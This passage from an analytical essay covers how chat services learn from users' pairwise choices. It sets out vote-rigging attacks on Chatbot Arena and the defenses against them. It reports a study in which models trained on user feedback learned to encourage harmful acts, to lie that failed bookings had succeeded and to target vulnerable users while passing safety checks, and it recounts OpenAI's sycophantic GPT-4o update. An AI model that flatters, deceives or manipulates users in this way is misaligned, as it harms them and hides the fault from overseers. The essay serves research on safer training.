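None of these studies used the customers of a deployed chat service, and neither study with real people trained a language model on their choices. The simulators may also be easier to learn from than real users. In both Google DeepMind experiments, the simulated choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which the learner's reward model also assumes. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, the simulator always picks the answer with the higher score. When they replaced it with GPT-4o-mini, a language model whose choices are less consistent, APL learned quickly at first but ended up doing worse than ordinary sampling.

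## What noisy and manipulated choices add to the cost

Real users, unlike simulated ones, may choose hastily or dishonestly. A user short of time may pick an answer at random, and another may favor whichever answer is longer, better formatted or on the left. Someone who sees no difference may still have to pick one, and a few people may vote for an answer they know is worse in order to mislead the service. Collecting more comparisons makes up for random picks but doesn't remove a bias toward long answers. If the service gives each vote less weight to guard against dishonest ones, it has to keep showing users doubtful answers for longer.

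### Random picks

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of picks are coin tosses, and the better answer wins a share $p$ of the rest. Its observed win rate is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

which is only $1-\varepsilon$ times as far from one half as $p$ is. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of that distance, so random picks multiply it by about $1/(1-\varepsilon)^2$. If 30% of picks are random, the number roughly doubles. An answer that wins 62% of sincere comparisons needs about 130 of them instead of 63, and one that wins 51% needs 19,600 instead of 9,600. If users act on whatever they pick, the total expected chosen-answer loss of the 62% contest rises from 12 to 27, because more users see the pair and the careless ones take the weaker answer half the time.

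Random picks also shrink the utility gaps that the reward model learns. In the running example, A would beat B 59% of the time instead of 62%, so the reward model would estimate their gap at 0.35 instead of 0.5. It would still rank them correctly, but KL-regularized training would favor A less than it should. More data doesn't correct this. With 30% random picks, even a perfect answer would win at most 85% of the time, so the service could estimate $\varepsilon$ from pairs with an obvious winner and allow for it in the formula.

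The OpenAI and Google disclosures described earlier don't include the share of picks that are random. The iPad user in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* suspects that frustrated users may be sabotaging their feedback, but that is one person's guess. In the tutoring benchmark by Puech and colleagues, two researchers agreed on 70% of comparisons, which gives a rough upper limit on how often careful judges pick at random. If random picks caused all their disagreements, each researcher would have picked at random about 37% of the time, which would multiply the comparisons needed by 2.5. Close contests and honest differences of opinion probably explain most of the disagreement, so the true share was likely much lower, though hurried customers could pick at random more often than these researchers did.

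### Bias that more comparisons don't remove

A service can turn position bias into noise by randomly choosing which answer goes on the left, but it may still need many more comparisons if the bias is strong. Suppose the left position adds 0.5 points of utility for users, and answer A beats answer B 73% of the time from the left and 50% from the right. The average is 62%, about the same as with no bias. If the left position adds 2 points, the average falls to 55%, and the service needs about five times as many comparisons.

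Length bias is harder to remove because length is part of the answer itself. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 points, but B is longer and users give it 0.6 points of credit for its length. B then wins 52.5% of comparisons. After about 1,500 comparisons, the service's confidence that B is better would reach 95%, and further exploration would only raise it. Every later user would get B and lose 0.5 points.

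Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, list corrections for length and style among the safeguards of Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site now called LMArena. A standard way to make such a correction is to add the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B+\gamma(\ell_A-\ell_B))}}$$

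Here $\ell$ is an answer's length and $\gamma$ is the credit users give for it, which the service estimates together with the utilities. The service can estimate both only if length and quality vary separately in the data. If the better answers are always the shorter ones, it cannot separate the two effects, however many comparisons it collects. It might then have to explore deliberately by showing A beside a padded version of A that it expects to be worse.

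The correction also assumes that liking length is a mistake. Someone who wants all the arithmetic behind a mortgage gets real value from a longer answer, and the pick alone doesn't distinguish that user from one who was merely impressed. The service needs outside evidence, such as paid raters who check whether the longer answer contains anything more. (The same is true when users honestly prefer a harmful answer.)

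### Forced choices between equals

A random pick between two equally good answers does no damage in itself, but when users have no real preference, small biases determine which answer they pick. With the same 0.6 points of credit for length, the longer of two equally good answers wins 65% of comparisons, and the service learns to favor longer answers.

A tie button can reduce the number of comparisons a service needs. Suppose 30% of users see no difference between two answers and the other 70% pick the better one 62% of the time. If everyone has to choose, the service needs about 130 comparisons. If indifferent users can declare a tie and the service ignores those votes, it needs about 90. Chatbot Arena lets visitors declare a tie or abstain, and it counts a tie as one win for each model. The iPad user asks for something similar in ChatGPT, with an optional comment such as "Both were too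 similar" and a way to request a new answer when both are unsatisfactory.

### How many dishonest votes reverse a result

Now suppose that some voters always choose the worse answer, and that they cast a share $f$ of the votes on a pair. The better answer wins $(1-f)p$ of the votes, which falls below one half when

$$f > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

| Win rate of the better answer among sincere voters | Dishonest share that reverses the result | Dishonest votes needed against 10,000 sincere ones | Loss on each later prompt if the service adopts the worse answer |
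|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2% | 200 | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | 9% | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 0.62 | 19% | 2,400 | 0.49 |
| 0.88 | 43% | 7,600 | 1.99 |

Near ties take the fewest dishonest votes to reverse, but reversing one does users the least harm. In the first three rows, each dishonest vote adds about the same loss, roughly 0.0002 points on every later prompt. Random picks make reversal easier. If 30% of the other votes are random, the share of dishonest votes needed to reverse the 62% contest falls from 19% to 14%.

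Utility may be the wrong measure of the damage, however. Two answers that recommend different brands of the same headache pill are nearly tied in quality, so a small share of dishonest votes can decide which brand the service recommends. That share is measured against the votes on that kind of answer, which may be a small fraction of all votes. Suppose a service collects 100,000 comparisons a day and 500 of them concern headache pills. Reversing a 55% preference would take about 10,000 dishonest votes across the whole service but only about 50 on that topic.

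### Why efficient exploration is easier to mislead

These figures assume that the service keeps collecting votes on the pair. An efficient dueling-bandit algorithm soon stops comparing answers that seem to be losing, which leaves few sincere votes to outweigh false ones. *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) shows that standard algorithms can have linear regret after a number of altered choices on the order of $\log T/\Delta_{\min}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the best answer's win rate against its closest rival, minus one half.

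Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied RUCB, the algorithm that gives losing answers another chance, in *Dueling Bandit*. They prove that someone who can alter recorded choices can make RUCB show a favored answer almost all the time, and that the number of alterations grows only with $\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. A billion rounds takes only about 50% more alterations than a million, so the altered share of all choices shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows. In their simulations, the favored answer was the weakest of ten and won as little as 5% of its comparisons with the best.

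This attacker is more powerful than a dishonest user, who can vote only on the pairs the service shows them. Changing other people's recorded picks would require something like breaking into the service's logs. The result still shows that a low overall rate of false choices doesn't guarantee safety when the algorithm bases its decisions on a small number of comparisons.

### Keeping every answer in play

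Agarwal and colleagues' remedy, called Winner Isolation With Recourse, never drops an answer completely. It works as follows:

1. The service keeps its current favorite in one slot and draws a challenger at random for the other. The smaller an answer's estimated gap from the best, the more often it appears.
2. If the challenger has won most of its comparisons with the favorite so far, it becomes the new favorite.
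3. The service divides its run into periods whose length grows geometrically. At the end of each period, it estimates the gaps again, using only the choices from that period.

Altered choices from an early period therefore lose their influence on later estimates, and a good answer that lost unfairly will reappear. The algorithm doesn't require the number of altered choices to be specified in advance.

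Once the estimates are accurate, B would appear as the challenger about ten times as often as C. But at the start, the algorithm treats all three answers alike. For a million rounds and 95% confidence, the published settings make the first period more than 300,000 rounds long, so C would appear as the challenger about 100,000 times. Without an attacker, a few comparisons would be enough to identify C as a poor answer. A developer would surely shorten the period, but the proof wouldn't cover the shorter version.

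### Giving less weight to uncertain comparisons

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, take a different approach that suits answers with known features. Their algorithm, RCDB, gives the pick in round $i$ a weight of

$$w_i = \min\left\{1, \frac{a}{\sigma_i}\right\}$$

when it estimates users' preferences. Here $\sigma_i$ is the service's uncertainty about that comparison, based on earlier data, and $a$ is a threshold. If $a$ is 0.1, a pick between two familiar answers with an uncertainty of 0.05 counts fully, while a pick with an uncertainty of 0.5 counts as a fifth of a vote.

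RCDB gives less weight to picks about unfamiliar kinds of answers, because one false pick there can move its estimates a long way. It can't tell a false pick from a sincere one, so it discounts both. The service sets $a$, which scales these weights, in inverse proportion to the number of altered choices it wants to tolerate. If it doubles its tolerance, a pick that counted as a fifth of a vote counts as a tenth, and the uncertainty takes longer to shrink. Because RCDB chooses pairs partly by a bonus for uncertainty, users then see the doubtful answers in more rounds.

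Lyu and colleagues' defense makes this cost easy to calculate. It adds a third term to RUCB's optimistic win rate:

$$\frac{\alpha M \sqrt{\ln t}}{K^2 N}$$

Here $M$ is the number of altered choices to tolerate, $K$ is the number of answers, $N$ is the number of times the service has compared the pair, and $\alpha$ is the same setting as in ordinary RUCB. Suppose C wins a tenth of its comparisons with A, and $\alpha$ is 0.51 as before. At round 100, ordinary RUCB sets C aside after 15 comparisons. With three answers and a tolerance of 50 altered choices, the modified version does so after 40, which adds 25 points of strong regret.

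Even that margin is too small to cover the worst case. Fifty altered choices can shift an observed win rate by $50/N$, but the added term at round 100 is only about $6/N$. With a margin that covered the full shift, the service would need 176 comparisons before it could set C aside. The proof avoids this problem because its guarantee starts only after $e^{K^4/\alpha^2}$ rounds, which is about $10^{135}$ for three answers. In simulations with ten answers, 500,000 rounds and up to about 7,000 altered choices, though, the defended algorithm's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

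### What each altered choice costs

The table compares how much regret each altered choice adds to the upper bounds for four algorithms, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors. The example runs for a million rounds and uses either three answers, where the winner of the closest contest is chosen 62% of the time, or ten features, with utilities that span two points. The papers measure regret differently, so only large differences between rows mean much.

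| Method | Added regret per altered choice | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | $K^2/\Delta_{\min}$ | 73 |
| *Versatile Dueling Bandits* | 1 | 1 |
| Di and colleagues | $d/\kappa$ | 95 |
| Lyu and colleagues | $\sqrt{\ln T}$ | 4 |

In Di and colleagues' bound, $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the lowest slope of the choice curve. If utilities spanned five points instead of two, the added regret would rise from 95 to about 1,500. The much smaller figure for *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) comes from Di and colleagues' own comparison of methods. That method applies to a fixed list of answers, so a chat service that gets a new prompt nearly every time can't use it directly.

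No algorithm can entirely avoid the cost that altered choices add. Agarwal and colleagues prove this with an example in which an attacker makes the worse of two answers, B, look better than A. By changing about a quarter of the picks between them, the attacker makes A's win rate appear to be 38% instead of 62%. The service's records then look the same as they would if B were better. A service that relies on those records will show B too often, while one that ignores them would show A too often if B really were better. Each altered choice can hide the truth for about four rounds. When the answers are closer in quality, it hides the truth for more rounds, but each of those rounds adds less to the cost, so the minimum total is proportional to the number of altered choices.

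Making some algorithms more robust to corrupted choices also raises their regret when every choice is sincere. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) examines this effect in Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, a search algorithm that tests random changes to a ranking. If tuning it to tolerate more corruption moves the growth rate of regret from $T^{0.75}$ to $T^{0.9}$, regret over a million rounds becomes about eight times as large, other things being equal.

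A service using RCDB has to choose in advance how many altered choices to tolerate. If there are more than that, Di and colleagues' bound allows regret to grow linearly. The service can set the tolerance at about $\sqrt{T}$, or about 1,000 altered choices in a million rounds, without changing how fast its regret grows. Di and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can do much better against an attacker who sees each pick before deciding whether to alter it. But 1,000 in a million is only 0.1%, and the reversal thresholds in the earlier table start at 2%. The guarantees therefore cover occasional false votes much better than a campaign that supplies a steady share of all votes.

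Di and colleagues tested RCDB on synthetic data, where it beat earlier algorithms under several kinds of attack. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) covers choices that can arrive late as well as altered, when the service doesn't know whether the delays are random or deliberate. A chat service that updates once a week has a similar problem, because it keeps showing pairs before it has learned from the earlier ones.

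### When preferences can change in any way

Other results drop the assumption that most choices follow a stable pattern. In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021) let an adversary set the preferences in every round. They compare the learner with the Borda winner, the single option that would have won most often against randomly chosen opponents. Their algorithm's regret grows as $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do better.

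A rough calculation explains the rate. The service can estimate how an option does against random opponents by showing random pairs in a share $\rho$ of rounds, which adds about $\rho T$ to regret. The errors that remain add about $\sqrt{KT/\rho}$. The two amounts are equal when $\rho = (K/T)^{1/3}$, which makes each $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For three answers and a million rounds, the service would show random pairs in 1.4% of rounds, and regret would be on the order of 14,000. Under weak regret, Hilgendorf proved a bound of order $\sqrt{KT\log K}$, or about 1,800 in the same case.

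*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) also lets the displayed pair affect what the user does next, as a chatbot's answer affects the follow-up question. Its algorithm has a fixed chance of showing a random pair at every step. The effect on later steps multiplies the main term of the lowest achievable regret by the cube root of the number of steps, so that term doubles in an eight-turn conversation.

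These guarantees protect a service better against changing tastes than against dishonest votes. They measure regret against whatever preferences the adversary sets, as if those were users' true preferences. If dishonest voters made C the most frequent winner, an algorithm that learned to show C would have low regret by this measure, even though users would be worse off.

### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

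The most concrete evidence on manipulation comes from leaderboards. Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. A high rank is valuable publicity, and models with adjacent ranks can be nearly tied.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many votes it would take to promote a model ranked 129th with 2,443 votes. On a simulated leaderboard, 126 dishonest votes moved it up one place, and 1,246 moved it up 50. These figures assume the voter always recognizes the model. If the voter is right 90% of the time, they rise only to 136 and 1,383. But they count only votes on pairs that include the model, and on a site with over 190 models, about one pair in a hundred does. According to Min and colleagues, moving a model up one place this way takes going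 through more than 10,000 comparisons.

Min and colleagues found that far fewer votes can be enough, because one statistical fit sets all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the target's rank. In their simulations, hundreds of rigged votes improved a model's position in a record of about 1.7 million votes, of which 500 would be 0.03%. In one demonstration, about 27,000 new sincere votes moved the model Phi-3-small up one place, while the most effective rigging moved it up 15. The team replayed past votes instead of interfering with the live site, and had told its operators about the weakness in September 2024.

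*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that LMArena rankings are also vulnerable to strategic choices of which models to enter and which prompts to ask. Its dataset is smaller than the full leaderboard, so moving a model on the live site would probably take more votes. Its main results assume voters can identify the models, and the paper leaves tests on live rankings to future work.

### From votes to training

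A reward model has the same weakness as a leaderboard, because it also generalizes from each vote to answers that weren't in the pair. The harm to users depends on how strongly training favors answers the reward model scores highly. Suppose dishonest votes raise one answer's score by a full point, and the reference model writes that answer once in 100,000 tries. With a strong KL penalty ($\eta = 1$), the answer is still rare after training, but with a weak one ($\eta = 10$), the updated model writes it 18% of the time.

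Planned exploration adds to the risk from false votes. Under ordinary sampling, voters rarely see an unusual answer, so they have few chances to promote it. A bonus for uncertainty shows it to more users while the service has few sincere votes to offset false ones. Down-weighting uncertain comparisons, as RCDB does, limits the damage but also slows the learning that justified showing the answer.

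All of this evidence comes from proofs, synthetic data and simulations on past votes. Neither these studies nor the OpenAI and Google disclosures document a successful attack on the training of a deployed chat product. One could still have happened, since an outsider would have trouble telling a manipulated update from an ordinary bad one.

### Limits, identity checks and filters

A chat service has an advantage over a public leaderboard because it decides when to ask for a vote. If it shows pairs on 1% of prompts, an account that sends 100 prompts a day gets about one vote a day. The 10,000 daily votes in the earlier example would then require about 10,000 accounts. Fifty votes on headache pills would require far fewer, so a service should also check how many of the votes on each topic come from new or related accounts.

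Chatbot Arena looks for bots and unusual voting patterns, and it discards votes when an answer reveals which model wrote it. Min and colleagues think that daily vote limits per internet address could stop manipulation that needs more than 10,000 votes. With a limit of 20 votes, for example, casting 10,000 votes in one day would take 500 addresses, but casting 400 would take only 20 addresses. They tested several defenses and still call for stronger ones. Requiring a verified or paying account would make false votes harder or more expensive to cast, but it would exclude sincere users who want to stay anonymous.

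Filters can also remove careless picks, such as one made three seconds after two long answers appear, which is unlikely to be informed. Another filter shows users an obviously bad answer beside a good one and discards the votes of anyone who picks the bad one. In the running example, a sincere user would choose the bad answer, C, over the good one, A, 12% of the time. After three such tests, the filter would have caught 88% of random voters but also 32% of sincere ones, and everyone would have seen three bad answers. A dishonest voter could pass the tests by answering them correctly.

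A safer check is to have paid raters judge a random sample of the pairs that users have already seen, which doesn't expose users to any more answers. With 200 pairs, the raters' win rate for one model over another has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A large gap between that rate and the users' own would justify investigating, although the raters and users might simply have different tastes. The check would miss the one-point shift that is enough to reverse the result when a model wins 51% of comparisons.

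## When users choose the answer that harms them

Even if a service removes every careless or dishonest vote, it can still learn the wrong thing from the sincere ones. Strong regret, weak regret and chosen-answer loss all depend on utility, which the service can estimate only from users' picks. The theory therefore assumes that the answer users tend to pick is better for them.

Suppose C, the worst of the three answers in the running example, flatters the user. Its true utility is still −1.0, but users choose as though it were 1.5, so they pick it over A 62% of the time and over B 73% of the time.

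| Answer the service settles on | Regret per prompt, estimated from picks | Actual loss per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 2.0 |

As the service moves from A to C, its measured regret falls to zero while users' actual loss rises to 2 points.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

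OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and the weight it gives each one shapes how the model behaves. This update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed ChatGPT's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

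OpenAI's test included side-by-side picks but didn't reveal that the model flattered people. The company's account mentions these picks only as a test metric, so the case doesn't show that training on pairwise choices causes such flattery.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favorable results. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

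*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI A/B tested a handful of candidate versions and that one, called HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language.

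OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided to withdraw the update, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The full rollback began on Monday and took about a day.

OpenAI rolled back only to GG, a late-March version that Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe as sycophantic, because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. In August, the company released GPT-5, a less validating default model. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. They don't attribute these cases to HH, which was in service for only a few days, and a list of cases can't show how many the chatbot caused.

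### What people reward

Votes on Chatbot Arena show which qualities people reward when they compare two answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 5,200 pairs of answers from the site in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, label the answers for 29 properties, such as friendliness and factual errors. They then estimated how much each property changed an answer's chance of winning, all else being equal.

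The answer with fewer severe errors won 63% of the time, compared with 52% for the answer with fewer moderate errors and 49% for the one with fewer minor errors. In the Bradley–Terry model, having fewer severe errors gives an answer an advantage of about 0.5 points, the same as the gap between A and B, while having fewer moderate errors gives it only 0.1. GPT-4-Turbo chose the answer with fewer severe errors 76% of the time.

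People also disliked answers in which the model admitted its limits. When they had expressed an opinion in the prompt, they rewarded support for that opinion more than any other quality. These estimates rely on GPT-4-Turbo's labels, and the researchers who checked them agreed with 85% of its error labels. The data also can't distinguish people who overlook an error from people who don't mind it, but training on their choices affects the model the same way in either case.

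Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to test whether such preferences harm people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half used a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and half used one that did not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

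The final paper, published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added another experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants. Telling people whether a human or an AI had written the advice did not significantly change its effect on their judgment. Across 11 language models, AI answers affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human answers did.

The experiments measured whether people intended to make up with the other person, not whether they later did. Each participant saw only one kind of response. Someone who saw the flattering and candid answers side by side might notice the flattery, which would make pairwise choices better to learn from than thumbs ratings. But the Chatbot Arena voters did see two answers, and they still favored answers that agreed with them.

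Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern among users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, value judgments that weren't their own, or actions against their values. Of the 1.5 million conversations they sampled, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and severe potential for the other two harms was rarer still.

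To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

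Ratings can therefore reflect harm if users notice it before they rate. The comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer.

### Training a model on feedback that rewards harm

These studies show what people like, but not what a model will learn from it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. Their main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which is small by current standards, and went as follows:

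1. The model talked with simulated users about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions or politics.
2. Another language model, playing the user, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. The researchers trained the chat model to make well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely.
4. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped improving.

The original model had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds, it began encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

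In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded harmful responses. In a later version, only 2% of users in the conversations about personal problems did. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The safeguards worked poorly. Drawing up to 75% of the training data from standard safety datasets hardly reduced the harmful behavior, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

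Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the trained model scored the same as the original.

The experiment can't show how often real users would reward such behavior, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward it. Like the GPT-4o update, it also used ratings rather than pairwise choices. But a model can learn harmful behavior even if most users don't reward it, as long as it can identify the users who will.

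### What a more efficient explorer would do

Williams and colleagues' model found these behaviors through random sampling alone, with no bonus for uncertainty, so ordinary sampling doesn't protect against a bad signal. The researchers expect better exploration to make manipulation more effective, but they didn't test this.

A rough calculation shows how much sooner a service might find a harmful answer that users prefer. Suppose the current model almost always writes A and writes the flattering C once in 1,000 answers. Users pick C over A 62% of the time, so by the earlier rule of thumb the service needs 63 comparisons to conclude that C is better. Under ordinary sampling, C appears in about one pair in 500, so this takes about 31,500 prompts. A service that generates 16 candidates per prompt, as Asghari and colleagues' does, produces C for about one prompt in 63. If it shows C whenever it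 appears, because so few users have compared it, it needs about 4,000 prompts.

If both services then switch to C, the more efficient one serves the harmful answer on 27,500 prompts where the other still serves A, which adds 55,000 points of loss at 2 points per prompt. Its measured regret is lower throughout those prompts, so by that measure its exploration appears successful.

A limit set by a trusted model doesn't prevent this if the service calculates the limit from users' choices. With A as the baseline, C appears to be the best answer available because users usually choose it over A. At $\alpha = 0.05$, showing C once would therefore add 0.14 to the budget for further experiments.

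### Would a small trial catch the fault?

Advocates of planned exploration can reply that finding C sooner also gives the company an earlier chance to see what is wrong with it. If C first appears in a small, monitored trial, the company can remove it before it reaches everyone else.

The small trial of GPT-4o looked good, and OpenAI recognized the fault only after the full release. The trial's metrics measured whether users liked the model, which the new training signal also rewarded, so the trial didn't reveal the training's mistake.

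The full release revealed the problem within days. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's most vocal users complained right away, but a small trial might not have included enough of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one user in 10,000 complained publicly, a trial with 10,000 users would produce one complaint and the full audience would produce 50,000. Even with that audience, OpenAI didn't withdraw GG, which was also sycophantic.

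Reading the conversations from a trial can reveal rare harm that doesn't show up in the averages. If 2% of users are getting harmful advice, a random sample of 200 users' conversations will include about four of them, and the chance of including none is less than 2%. If a harm affects one conversation in a thousand, reviewers would need to read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. They would also have to recognize the harm, and companies can't freely read private chats. Sharma and colleagues addressed both the volume and the privacy problem by using software to classify the conversations and report only summaries.

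### Waiting for the outcome

Fortune (2025) reported after the rollback that experts saw no easy fix for sycophancy. Targeted measures might help a little, but solving the problem would take bigger changes to how companies develop and train models.

One possible change is to ask users later how things turned out. Sharma and colleagues recommend research on training signals that include long-term outcomes, and their finding about regret suggests that later feedback would be informative. But most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated still held those beliefs. If a chatbot convinces someone that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault, that user may still call the advice excellent a month later.

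Delayed feedback is also scarce. If one user in 20 answers a follow-up question, a contest that needs 63 comparisons requires showing users 1,260 pairs. Planned exploration could reduce that number, but the service would still have to wait a month for the result.

### Signals that don't depend on approval

A company can also combine users' picks with a signal that doesn't depend on what users like, such as paid experts' judgments. Williams and colleagues consider paid raters harder to manipulate than users, because a model usually has no information about the rater, so it can't tailor its answer to their weaknesses.

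How well the combination works depends on the weights. Suppose experts judge utility correctly, and the service gives users' picks a share $w$ of the weight. The flattering C is 2 points worse than A but seems 0.5 points better to users, so it outscores A only when

$$0.5\,w > 2\,(1-w)$$

which means that $w$ must exceed 80%. Now take an answer that flatters more subtly. It is only 0.2 points worse than A, and users again choose as though it were 0.5 points better. It outscores A once $w$ exceeds 29%. A mixture can therefore block extreme flattery and still let the milder kind through. It also shows how adding a new signal can undo a balance that worked before, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

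Sharma and colleagues tested one existing mixture, a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgment, generated 32 responses to each and had the reward model pick the best. This changed the rate of such responses little, so the reward model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for them nor corrected for it. The researchers propose adding a signal that explicitly rewards supporting the user's own judgment.

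Signals drawn from users' behavior aren't independent in this sense, but some do less harm than others. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2024), Pang, Roller and colleagues used conversations with Meta's BlenderBot to predict how users would react to each of 20 candidate replies. Choosing the reply most likely to get any response raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%. Choosing the one most likely to get a joyful response of at least five words lowered it to 8.5%. But a signal based on joy might have worsened GPT-4o's problem, because flattery pleases people.

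### Checks that can block a launch

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give hands-on testing more weight. Giving hands-on testing more weight is the most direct response to what went wrong, because the expert testers' doubts were the main warning OpenAI had before the launch. OpenAI also announced an opt-in test phase, which could mislead the company again if it judges the results by how much the volunteers like the model.

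The checks can miss harm that is subtle or aimed at particular users. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a language model acting as judge could recognize open encouragement of harmful behavior but often missed subtler steering. The researchers also warn that a check may miss targeted harm unless it uses conversations like those in the training data. A chat service therefore needs to test with prompts from the kinds of users who might reward harmful answers, as well as with a standard set of questions.

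A launch check also limits how quickly a service can learn. Asghari and colleagues' method updates the model after every 64 choices, which is too often for testers to approve each update. The service would have to collect choices with one approved version and release the next only after review. Weekly reviews could cancel the speed advantage of planned exploration, just as weekly updates could.

OpenAI's later experience suggests that it will also face pressure to relax such checks. A team of psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, though it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over long conversations. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting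 with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH's popularity in the A/B test shows that the version most likely to meet that goal may be one that fails a behavior check.
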